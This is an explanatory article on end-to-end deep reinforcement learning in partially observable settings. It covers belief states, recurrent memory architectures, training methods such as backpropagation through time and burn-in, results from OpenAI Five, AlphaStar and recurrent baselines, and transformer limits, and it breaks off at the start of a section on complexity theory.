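# End-to-end deep reinforcement learning under partial observability, and why it works without a theory

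## Acting without seeing the whole state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. Many tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent's sensors deliver only part of the information it needs to choose well. A robot's camera does not show the next corridor, and a doctor works from test results that are only indirect evidence of the disease. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) adds the game of Battleship, where each shot reveals a little of the opponent's layout, and deciding when to feed a baby whose hunger the parent has to guess. In all of these tasks, earlier observations carry information about the current state, so a good agent needs some form of memory.

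End-to-end deep reinforcement learning is one way to train an agent to act without seeing the whole state. Engineers take a neural network that has a memory, let it act, and adjust all of its parts together to increase the reward. Nobody tells the network what to remember. These agents do well on many tasks, including kinds of tasks that are theoretically intractable in the worst case, and researchers still disagree about why. Their disagreement is hard to follow without the standard mathematical form of the problem, which is fairly simple and older than deep learning.

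### The decision problem

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the whole state of its environment. At each step the environment is in one of a set of states, s, and the agent chooses an action a from a set of actions. The agent receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent aims to find one that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. There is always a best policy that is a fixed table from states to actions, so an agent that sees the state can act optimally without memory.

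A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The latent state still affects the rewards and transitions, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), from which much of the later literature takes its definitions, defines a POMDP as a tuple (𝒮, 𝒜, T, R, Ω, O). In the paper's best-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before opening one. The tiger's two possible locations are the latent states, A and B, and listening identifies the correct one 85% of the time.

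| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒮 | the latent states | A and B |
| 𝒜 | the actions | take a reading, commit to A, commit to B |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | a reading leaves the state as it is; after a commitment a fair coin picks a new one |
| R(s, a) | expected reward for action a in state s | −1 for a reading, +10 for a correct commitment, −100 for a wrong one |
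| Ω | the possible observations | "A" and "B" |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | after a reading, 0.85 for the true state and 0.15 for the other |

Many authors add the discount factor and a starting distribution over the latent states to the tuple. In the example, the starting distribution gives each latent state equal probability.

Under partial observability, a policy that uses only the latest observation can do badly because it can't distinguish places that look the same. Baisero's lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* illustrates this with a small maze in which the agent sees only the three-by-three patch of cells around it. Any fixed rule from patches to moves fails from one of the two starting sides. A rule that picks moves at random with the right odds reaches the goal from both sides, but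 wastes steps. A fixed rule that also uses memory reaches the goal from both sides.

### Histories and beliefs

An agent's history at step t is the full list of its observations and actions so far in the episode, which is the most it could remember. The history includes actions because they can change the latent state without the observations showing it. For example, a parent who remembers the baby's crying but forgets the feeding that followed will be wrong about whether the baby is hungry.

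No policy can use more information than the history holds, and in principle one could treat each history as a state and solve the resulting MDP. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024) call the curse of history in *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs*. With three actions and two observations, a history can continue in six ways at every step, so there are about 60 million different histories after ten steps. In practice an agent almost never meets the same long history twice, so it cannot learn separately what to do in each.

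The classical remedy is to compress the history into a belief, the probability distribution over latent states given that history. Write b(s) for the probability that the latent state is s. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every latent state s the environment might have been in, weighting each by its old probability b(s) and by the chance T(s, a, s′) that the action led from there to s′. The result is a prediction of the new state before any new evidence comes in. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then corrects the prediction by raising the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowering the rest. The denominator Pr(o | a, b) is the total probability of seeing o, found by adding up the numerator over every s′, and dividing by it makes the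 new probabilities sum to one.

In the two-state example, taking a reading does not change the latent state, so the prediction equals the old belief and only the correction changes it. Suppose the two states start out equally likely and the sensor shows "A". The numerators are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for A and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for B, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.85 in A. If the sensor shows "A" again, the numerators are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second reading is "B" instead, the numerators are equal and the belief returns to 0.5.

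The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of B. Even odds give a log-odds of zero. Each "A" reading adds ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, and each "B" reading subtracts the same amount. The log-odds therefore depend only on how many more readings there are of one kind than the other, not on their order or total number.

This form works only if the latent state never changes. Suppose instead that the state switches with probability 0.1 before every reading. A belief of 0.85 in A then falls to 0.78 at the prediction step, and a second "A" raises it to 0.95, compared with 0.97 when the state was fixed. However many "A" readings follow in a row, the belief never exceeds about 0.98. Older readings count for less because the state may have changed since, and no running total of readings captures that. The Bayes update accounts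 for it without modification, because T includes the switching.

### Why the belief is enough

Replacing a history of any length with a few probabilities loses information. For example, nobody can recover the order of the readings from a belief of 0.97. But the belief keeps everything in the history that is relevant to future reward.

The expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over latent states, weighted by b(s), so it depends on the history only through the belief. The same is true of the probability of each possible next observation. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and the observation by the update above. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore offer the same expected immediate reward for each action and the same chances of each next belief. By repeating the argument, they also offer the same prospects at every later step, so an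 agent gains nothing by treating them differently. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic of the history. The result goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which Kaelbling and colleagues cite for it. It turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and a best policy for this "belief MDP" is a best policy for the original problem.

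It matters that the belief is a whole distribution, because an agent that kept only the most probable latent state would act the same at 0.85 as at 0.97. In the example, committing at even odds has an expected reward of −45. At 0.85 the expected reward is still −6.5, because the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a correct choice. At 0.97 it is about +6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy for their version of the problem is to keep taking readings until one side leads by two, then commit. When they made the sensor right only 65% of the time, the required lead rose to five. Under both rules the agent commits at nearly the same belief, about 0.97 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

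The policy they found also doesn't need a belief. The agent can carry it out with a counter that runs from −2 to 2, without computing any probabilities. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a more general result. It covers any memory that the agent updates at each step from the memory's previous value, the agent's last action and the new observation. If the memory determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value, then a policy based on it alone can be as good as any policy based on the full history. The belief always meets both conditions, and other memories sometimes do. Frame stacking, which keeps a window of the last few observations, generally does not. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from control in which an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart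 but receives only velocities. A memory that sums the velocities over time recovers the missing positions without using probabilities.

So an agent can act optimally without tracking a belief, at least in some problems. The amount of memory it needs varies widely. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no known bound on the size of the smallest optimal controller in terms of the size of the problem, and that for some problems no finite controller is optimal.

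### What the belief requires

The update formula contains T and O, and an agent starting to learn in an unfamiliar environment knows neither. Even the 0.85 in the example is knowledge about the world. An agent without it can still count readings but cannot turn its count into a probability, because a lead of two means 0.97 with the good sensor and about 0.78 with the poor one. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model and leave how to acquire one to other work. Sinha and Mahajan conclude that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without estimating T and O, cannot use the belief at all.

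Planning is hard even with a correct model. It means finding a good action for every belief that might come up, and beliefs form a continuum even when there are only two latent states. One can plan on a grid of beliefs instead, but Dobson and colleagues note that the size of a fine enough grid grows exponentially with the number of latent states. In 1998, the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, though they found a very good solution to an 89-state robot navigation problem with approximate methods. Faster computers have raised these limits, but under standard assumptions about computation, theorems rule out any method that solves all POMDPs efficiently.

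### Two routes to an acting agent

One response is to learn the missing model. The agent gathers data, estimates T and O, runs the Bayes update inside the estimated model, and plans over the resulting beliefs. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) describes this as the main line of work on learning in POMDPs with no fixed end, and divides it into spectral and likelihood methods. Spectral methods recover the parameters from the algebraic structure of statistics of the data, while likelihood methods look for the parameters that make the data most probable. A recent example, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), uses a large language model to help construct the POMDP and then plans over beliefs in the model it selects.

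This approach produces a belief that people can inspect, and a planner can work out when a reading is worth taking. *VOiLA* (2026) adds that an agent can reuse a learned model for other tasks in the same environment. But learning, inference and planning all have to work, and each depends on the others. Planning with a wrong model leads to confident mistakes, and the data needed to correct the model may lie in places that the model predicts are not worth visiting. According to *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), no earlier method combining the three was both practical and backed by end-to-end guarantees.

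The other route skips the model. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from step to step. (The hidden state belongs to the network and the latent state to the environment, and the two are easy to confuse because many papers use "hidden state" for both.) With zₜ for the hidden state, oₜ for the new observation and aₜ₋₁ for the last action, the network computes

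zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and chooses its next action from zₜ. The same function f applies at every step, so the memory has a fixed size however long the history becomes. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts f and the rule for choosing actions together, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, describe the change from an ordinary model-free algorithm as a few lines of code. Nothing in the training objective mentions latent states, transition probabilities or beliefs.

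The two-state example shows why this can work. A hidden state of one number would be enough if f added 1 for every "A" and subtracted 1 for every "B", and the agent committed when the number reached 2 or −2. The network would not need to know the figure 0.85, because it could learn when to commit from the rewards of +10 and −100. The number equals the log-odds divided by 1.73, so the network would in effect be tracking the belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that memories almost this simple can do the same in a wider class of problems.

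Training may not find a good setting of the network even when one exists. Baisero describes a task with one good exit, one bad exit, and a priest, away from both, who knows which is which. The best plan is to walk to the priest, remember the answer and walk back. Baisero calls this plan "easy to execute" and "deviously hard to discover". The detour takes time and brings no reward until the network can remember the answer, but the network gets no practice at remembering until it makes the detour. A planner with a correct model could calculate the value of the visit in advance, whereas a network that learns from reward alone has to discover the visit and the use of memory together, by chance.

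The first route has stronger theoretical support. It has a proof that its summary of the past loses nothing of value, while the second route relies on a vector of numbers with no assigned meaning and a training signal that may give little information about what to store. Guarantees for the second route are few. Cayci and Eryilmaz wrote in 2024 that the theory was "in a nascent stage", and their own guarantees work well only where a short memory is enough. In *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks during training, up to an error from the limited memory. Their proof covers only agents that read a fixed window of recent steps, in problems where older events soon stop mattering. Yet when Ni and colleagues implemented the recurrent route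 carefully, it learned faster and performed better at the end of training than specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments, most of which other researchers had chosen to showcase those methods. This is surprising for an approach with so few guarantees. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of training data, and Baisero suspects that reward alone will not solve complex partial observability.

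## How recurrent agents are trained and what they have achieved

Training a recurrent agent means repeating a short loop millions of times. The agent acts, an algorithm works out which actions went better than expected, and small changes to the network make those actions more likely. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes each stage of this training for OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

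### One pass through the loop

At each step the agent first encodes its observation as a vector xₜ. An agent that receives pixels usually does this with a convolutional network, which scans the image for small visual patterns. OpenAI Five instead receives about 16,000 values from the game, such as the health and position of each visible unit. Many agents also include their last action and last reward in xₜ.

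The network then uses xₜ to update its hidden state from zₜ₋₁ to zₜ. It computes a probability for each available action from zₜ, and the agent draws its action aₜ from these probabilities. The critic estimates V(zₜ), the discounted reward still to come. The environment returns a reward rₜ and a new observation, and the next step begins.

After a stretch of play, the training algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected. For one step the difference is

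δₜ = rₜ + γV(zₜ₊₁) − V(zₜ)

Suppose the critic expected 4, and the action brought a reward of 1 and led to a situation worth 5. With γ close to 1, δₜ is about 2, so the action went better than expected. A single δₜ depends heavily on the critic, which is unreliable early in training. Adding up all the actual rewards until the end of the episode avoids that problem but brings in the luck of everything that happened later. OpenAI Five uses a compromise called generalized advantage estimation:

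Âₜ = δₜ + (γw)δₜ₊₁ + (γw)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives later steps more influence. OpenAI Five used 0.95, so a step's influence halves for about every 14 steps further into the future. The sum Âₜ estimates the action's advantage, or how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that followed. OpenAI Five did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one round of updates can change the action probabilities.

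The same update has to improve the memory. The hidden state at step t depends on what the network did at every earlier step, so the algorithm lays the steps out as one long network and applies the chain rule backwards. This is backpropagation through time. If Lₜ is the training error at step t, its dependence on the hidden state at an earlier step k is

∂Lₜ/∂zₖ = ∂Lₜ/∂zₜ · ∂zₜ/∂zₜ₋₁ · … · ∂zₖ₊₁/∂zₖ

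If remembering something at step k would have improved the action at step t, this product carries the correction back to step k, but it has one factor for every step in between. If each factor shrinks the correction by 10%, only about 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

Backpropagating through a long history takes a lot of memory, so engineers cut the history into windows and stop the gradient at the start of each one. OpenAI Five's windows were 16 steps long. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) points out that this is about 2.1 seconds of play, in games that could last an hour. OpenAI Five's discount factor was so close to 1 that a reward 14 minutes away still counted for more than a third of its full value.

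An agent trained on two-second windows can still learn long-term memory, partly because truncation stops only the gradient, while the hidden state carries over from one window to the next. The critic probably helps too. An event that will matter in ten minutes changes the reward the agent should expect now, so storing the event can improve the critic's estimate within the same window. OpenAI Five's critic and policy share the same memory, so the policy can use whatever the network stores to reduce the critic's errors. Blocking the critic's gradient from reaching the memory would test this explanation.

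### Gated and linear memories

The function that updates the hidden state has to preserve some information for a long time and replace other information quickly. The simplest recurrent networks rewrite the whole vector at every step and tend to lose old information. Gated networks learn when to write. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes, leaving out constant terms,

gₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁zₜ₋₁)

kₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂zₜ₋₁)

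cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(kₜ ⊙ zₜ₋₁))

zₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ zₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ cₜ

W and U are matrices that training adjusts, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vector cₜ is a candidate for the new memory, and kₜ sets how much of the old memory goes into it. Where the gate gₜ is near 0, the old value stays almost unchanged, and where it is near 1, the candidate replaces it. In Baisero's task with the priest, a good network would have gₜ near 1 when the priest answers and near 0 on the walk back. While gₜ is near 0, the factors in the gradient's long product are close to 1, so the training signal survives longer. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which OpenAI Five uses, is an older design based on the same principle.

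A linear recurrent memory drops the gates. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) computes

zₜ = Λzₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of the memory multiplies its old value by its own fixed number λ and adds something from the new input. With λ = 1, and an input of +1 for every "A" reading and −1 for every "B", this is exactly the counter that solves the two-state example. With λ = 0.9, a reading from ten steps ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. The λ can also be complex numbers, which lets an entry oscillate as it fades. Ordinary non-linear layers then turn zₜ into actions.

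This simplicity makes training easier. The gradient across k steps contains only the factor λᵏ, so it cannot explode if λ is at most 1 in size, and it fades slowly if λ is close to 1. A computer can also compute the hidden states for a whole sequence in parallel, because each is a weighted sum of past inputs. The drawback is that an LRU layer forgets at a fixed rate, regardless of its latest input. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes an intermediate design, the minGRU, whose gates depend on the new input but not on the hidden state. The update therefore remains linear in the hidden state, but an important observation can still open the gate.

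### Learning from old experience

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from recent play by nearly the same network and then throws the data away. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, so they usually need less interaction with the environment. Replay is harder with a recurrent agent, because a sequence from the buffer often starts in the middle of an episode and the network needs a hidden state to start from. The agent's original hidden state at that point is called stale, because it came from an older version of the network. The new version may store the same facts in different entries, so starting from the old vector can cause errors.

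The simplest remedy is to start every sequence with a hidden state of zeros, but then the network is never trained to use information from before the sequence. Another remedy is to replay each episode from its first step, which is slow for long episodes and produces closely related training data.

In 2019, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and developed a better training method, which they used in an agent called R2D2. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, explains the method. The buffer stores the old hidden state with each sequence, and the current network runs through the first part of the sequence without learning from it. Before learning begins, this "burn-in" brings the hidden state close to what the current network would have computed. R2D2 quadrupled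 the previous best result on 57 Atari games, using the same network design and settings for every game. The result is for the whole system, including distributed training, so it does not measure the benefit of burn-in alone.

Burn-in works because errors in a recurrent network's stored state fade as it processes more steps. In a linear memory with λ = 0.9, an error shrinks to about 1.5% of its original size after 40 steps, but with λ = 0.99, two-thirds of it remains. Burn-in therefore repairs the fast-fading parts of the memory well but the slow-fading parts, which hold old information, poorly. A longer burn-in helps but takes more computation. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses a much longer burn-in than the original R2D2, followed by a much shorter stretch of learning.

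On-policy training has a mild form of the same problem, because the network changes over several rounds of updates on the same batch of data. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) suggests that staleness may affect on-policy data less, but notes that its results differ from earlier ones.

### From flickering Pong to professional games

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, modified the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that had learned to play dozens of Atari games from pixels. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no memory, so it takes the last four screens as input, a technique called frame stacking. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM and gave the new network one screen at a time.

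Atari was a weak test of memory. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game among the 49 in the original DQN work that was still partially observable to an agent given the last four screens. So they made a version of Pong in which each screen goes blank with probability one half. The agent must work out where the ball is and how fast it is moving from the screens it has seen. They compared a memoryless network that receives ten screens at once with a recurrent network trained by backpropagation through ten time steps, so both learned from the same span of history. The recurrent network played well, and some of its units responded to events that no single screen shows, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. But they concluded that recurrence gave "no systematic advantage" over stacking screens in learning to play.

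On nine ordinary Atari games, only two differences in score between the recurrent and non-recurrent agents were statistically significant. The recurrent agent did better on Frostbite, scoring 2,875 to the other's 519, and worse on Beam Rider, scoring 3,269 to 6,923. Its clearest benefit appeared when both agents trained on normal screens and were then tested on flickering ones. Both scored lower, but the recurrent agent kept more of its score at every level of flickering.

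OpenAI Five had a much harder task. A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 steps, and the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step. Its network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in the LSTM. Five copies of the network, each with its own hidden state, controlled the five heroes. The agent learned by playing against its current self in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. At the peak, each update used almost three million time steps from up to 1,536 graphics processors. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equal to just over two years on a machine doing a million billion operations a second.

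In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The public games are the better evidence, because two games are too few to show whether people can find and exploit a weakness. It lost 42 of the public games, to 29 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing.

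OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules bought its items. Extra rewards for things like collecting resources were important for training. The agent shows that a recurrent agent can reach the top level of a game with hidden information, but Berner and colleagues could not practically test every design decision separately, so it is unclear how much of its skill came from memory.

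DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players must scout to find out what their opponent is building. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an early version beat two professionals 5–0 each. That version could see all visible units on the map at once, while human players have to move a camera. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, later beat a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

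The final version of AlphaStar used the camera and played the full game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it an LSTM "to deal with partial observability". They first trained it to imitate human games, then used reinforcement learning in a league that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and during training the critic also received information from the opponent's side of the game. In anonymous online matches, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, compared with 84% after imitation alone. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not show how it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and study it.

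### Plain agents and careful settings

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar cost far more than most researchers can spend. At ordinary scale, recurrent agents had a poor reputation until Ni and colleagues showed that a carefully implemented one could match specialised methods. Earlier researchers had often used recurrent agents as baselines for their own methods, but almost all of their implementations differed from one another. For example, the training sequences ranged from 1 to 2,048 steps.

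Ni and colleagues tried different settings on five groups of tasks. On the group that hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot, their agent beat a specialised method that learns a model in six of eight environments. In two tasks where the reward depends on much earlier actions, it needed about a hundredth as much experience as the specialised method. It did worse than the specialised method at making a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid run in directions that the agent had to discover.

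They then changed one setting at a time. The table gives cases where a change made a large difference.

| Change | Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm from TD3 to SAC | four-legged robot, positions only | 310.7 | 2,123.5 |
| Past rewards added to the input | walking robot, positions only | 981.6 | 1,345.0 |
| Training sequences cut from 64 steps to 5 | walking robot, velocities only | 121.4 | 264.3 |

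TD3 and SAC are both standard off-policy algorithms, but on the first task an agent trained with the wrong one lost more than 85% of its possible score. The choice between LSTM and GRU usually mattered little. In two simple tasks, an agent whose policy and critic shared one memory learned nothing, apparently because the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's. OpenAI Five's policy and critic also shared a memory, and it learned well, so the problem may be specific to these off-policy algorithms or to how researchers balance the two gradients.

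Careful tuning explains part of the result. Ni and colleagues report the best version of their agent for each group of tasks. They also trained agents that could see the latent state. These agents should have set an upper limit on performance, but they often did worse than the recurrent agent because they used settings chosen for it. The specialised methods might also have improved with the same tuning. But the result shows that many earlier failures of recurrent agents came from how people had built them.

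*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (Kiram, Youkana and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design in a more recent medical simulation, where agents learn to choose drug doses that kill a tumour while sparing normal cells. When the agents could see everything, the recurrent version of TD3 scored 389 and the memoryless version 368. With the number of normal cells hidden and noise added, the recurrent agent still averaged 380 over ten training runs (standard deviation 12), while the memoryless agent fell to −50 (standard deviation 252).

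The large gap may have little to do with remembering the distant past. The reward at each step is the normal-cell count minus the tumour size minus the dose, with the first two measured relative to their starting values. The recurrent agent's input includes past rewards, actions and noisy tumour readings, so it can estimate the hidden normal-cell count from the previous step by simple arithmetic. Kiram and colleagues found that agents trained on different lengths of history did about equally well in the long run, which fits this explanation. A memoryless agent that receives the last reward and dose would be a useful comparison. All the simulated patients had the same biology, so the result is weak evidence about treating real ones.

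### Transformers and recurrent memories

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, keeps earlier inputs. At each step it uses attention, which takes weighted averages of those inputs, with larger weights on the inputs it scores as more relevant. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists the fixed size of the hidden state and the need to process steps in order as limitations of recurrent networks. A transformer avoids both, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the history's length. Early transformers were also unstable in reinforcement learning, until a 2019 design called GTrXL added gates. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of transformers on reinforcement learning as "more modest" than their effect on supervised learning.

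*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is fundamental, starting from regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. One example, PARITY, contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Its machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

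Lu and colleagues turn any regular language into a POMDP. The agent sees a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it and receives a reward if it is right. The latent state includes the state of a finite automaton that recognises the language. An agent that can solve every POMDP can therefore recognise every regular language. They also prove two results about the limitations of transformers.

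A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long its input is. Lu and colleagues prove that such a transformer will fail to recognize the hardest regular languages at some string length, even if its width grows as any fixed power of the length. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision and that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most theorists believe.

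The second result covers easier languages, including PARITY, and does not assume limited precision. Changing one of n past symbols changes the transformer's output by an amount at most proportional to 1/n. In PARITY, changing one symbol always changes the right answer. So if the agent's action probabilities vary smoothly with the transformer's output, then on long strings the agent must behave almost the same in two cases that need opposite actions. A recurrent network can track parity for strings of any length by switching a single number each time a 1 arrives.

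These theorems rule out less than they might seem to. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value does not respond smoothly, because a tiny difference can change its choice. Lu and colleagues cite a transformer that recognises PARITY in this way. They also know of no benchmark with discrete states that belongs to the hardest class. Both theorems concern strings of unlimited length, while most agents face episodes of limited length.

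Experiments by Lu and colleagues give the argument more practical support. They compared an LRU, an LSTM and a GPT-style transformer. The LRU beat the transformer on all eight robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities. They write that the LSTM did too, but in their results it is behind the transformer on three of the eight. When the agents could observe the full state, all three did about equally well, so the differences come from partial observability.

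| Memory | Average score on the eight robot tasks | Regular languages, longer strings | Recalling one fact after a long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | 88.2 | second | about as good as the transformer, or better |
| LSTM | 74.6 | best | worst |
| Transformer | 39.3 | worst | good |

The last column comes from tasks where the agent sees a clue early and needs it much later. Attention suits these tasks because it can access the clue directly. The LSTM has to preserve the clue through every step in between, and learn to do so from a gradient that may have faded. For agents that must keep updating an estimate of a changing situation, the evidence favours recurrence. The LRU did well on both kinds of task, but it is not guaranteed to handle all regular languages. An LRU layer cannot switch a value when a 1 arrives, so for PARITY it has to count the 1s, and later layers must compute whether the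 total is odd.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models also act under partial observability. The model's context contains its instructions, its past actions and their results, so it is a history in the sense of the previous section. When the history becomes too long for the context, developers add an external memory that stores and retrieves notes.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents keep track of a task. Its benchmark, MemoryArena, has 701 tasks, each made of several parts that depend on earlier ones. In some, an agent plans a group trip as new travellers join and ask for things like a better-rated hotel than another traveller's. Averaged over the types of task, success rates ranged from 9% to 20% depending on the model and memory system, although similar systems score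 almost perfectly on tests of simple recall. No system completed a single group trip. The tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are older than today's best, so the rates probably understate what current agents can do.

Success fell as tasks went on. He and colleagues interpret this as "belief drift", in which small errors in the agent's picture of the task build up. That is plausible, but later parts of a task often have more conditions to satisfy, which would lower success even with perfect memory. External memory helped with some types of task but not others. One reason He and colleagues give is that nobody had trained the memory systems end to end with the agents that used them.

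### Where training fails

The most serious failures come from exploration. If success requires a long and specific series of actions, an agent that starts by acting at random may never see a reward. An agent choosing at random between two options at each step hits on a particular series of 20 choices about once in a million attempts. AlphaStar faced a worse version of this problem, because using air units well takes thousands of coordinated steps and using them badly is worse than not using them. Training therefore doesn't push an agent that has learned to fight on the ground toward using air units.

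Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human games helped AlphaStar, using a simplified version of its training. They rated agents on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Their full method reached 1,540, but only 149 without human data. AlphaStar needed human examples to get started, and reinforcement learning then took it from a good player to one of the best. OpenAI Five used no human games, but its designers gave it frequent extra rewards.

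Memory makes exploration harder when the agent has to search systematically. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 rooms. An agent that picks rooms at random needs 100 tries on average, and one that remembers every room it has checked needs about 50. An agent that has only begun to learn and remembers just the last ten rooms needs about 90. The number of tries in a single search varies by about 100 from luck alone, so the agent needs hundreds of searches to distinguish this small improvement from chance. Reward therefore gives only a weak signal for the first steps towards a good memory, even when the finished memory would be valuable. Baisero's task with the priest is an extreme case of this.

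Results also depend on luck, because each training run starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed. The same agent can succeed with one seed and fail with another. In Lu and colleagues' robot experiments, the LSTM scored 82.5, plus or minus 37, over five seeds on a hopping robot with hidden positions. Small differences between average scores in such experiments therefore mean little.

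Longer training sequences do not reliably fix poor memory either. Ni and colleagues found that going from 64 steps to 400 raised the score by 14% on one task, but the walking robot in the table above did better with 5. They recommend starting with a medium length and tuning it for each task. This tuning takes a long time because recurrent agents are slow to train. In one comparison, their agent needed much less experience than a specialised method but took 17.5 times as long to run for the same number of steps.

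## Why worst-case theory predicts failure

Theorists have proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find a good policy for every POMDP. Some of the proofs show that computing a good policy can take an impractical amount of time, even with a complete and correct model. Others show that an agent learning in an unfamiliar environment may need an impractical number of episodes. Both kinds of proof cover every possible method, including recurrent agents.

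### Planning with a complete model

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to need a huge search. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE.

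A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, and PSPACE-hard problems are even less likely to have one. Nobody has proved this, so most of the results below are conditional on it.

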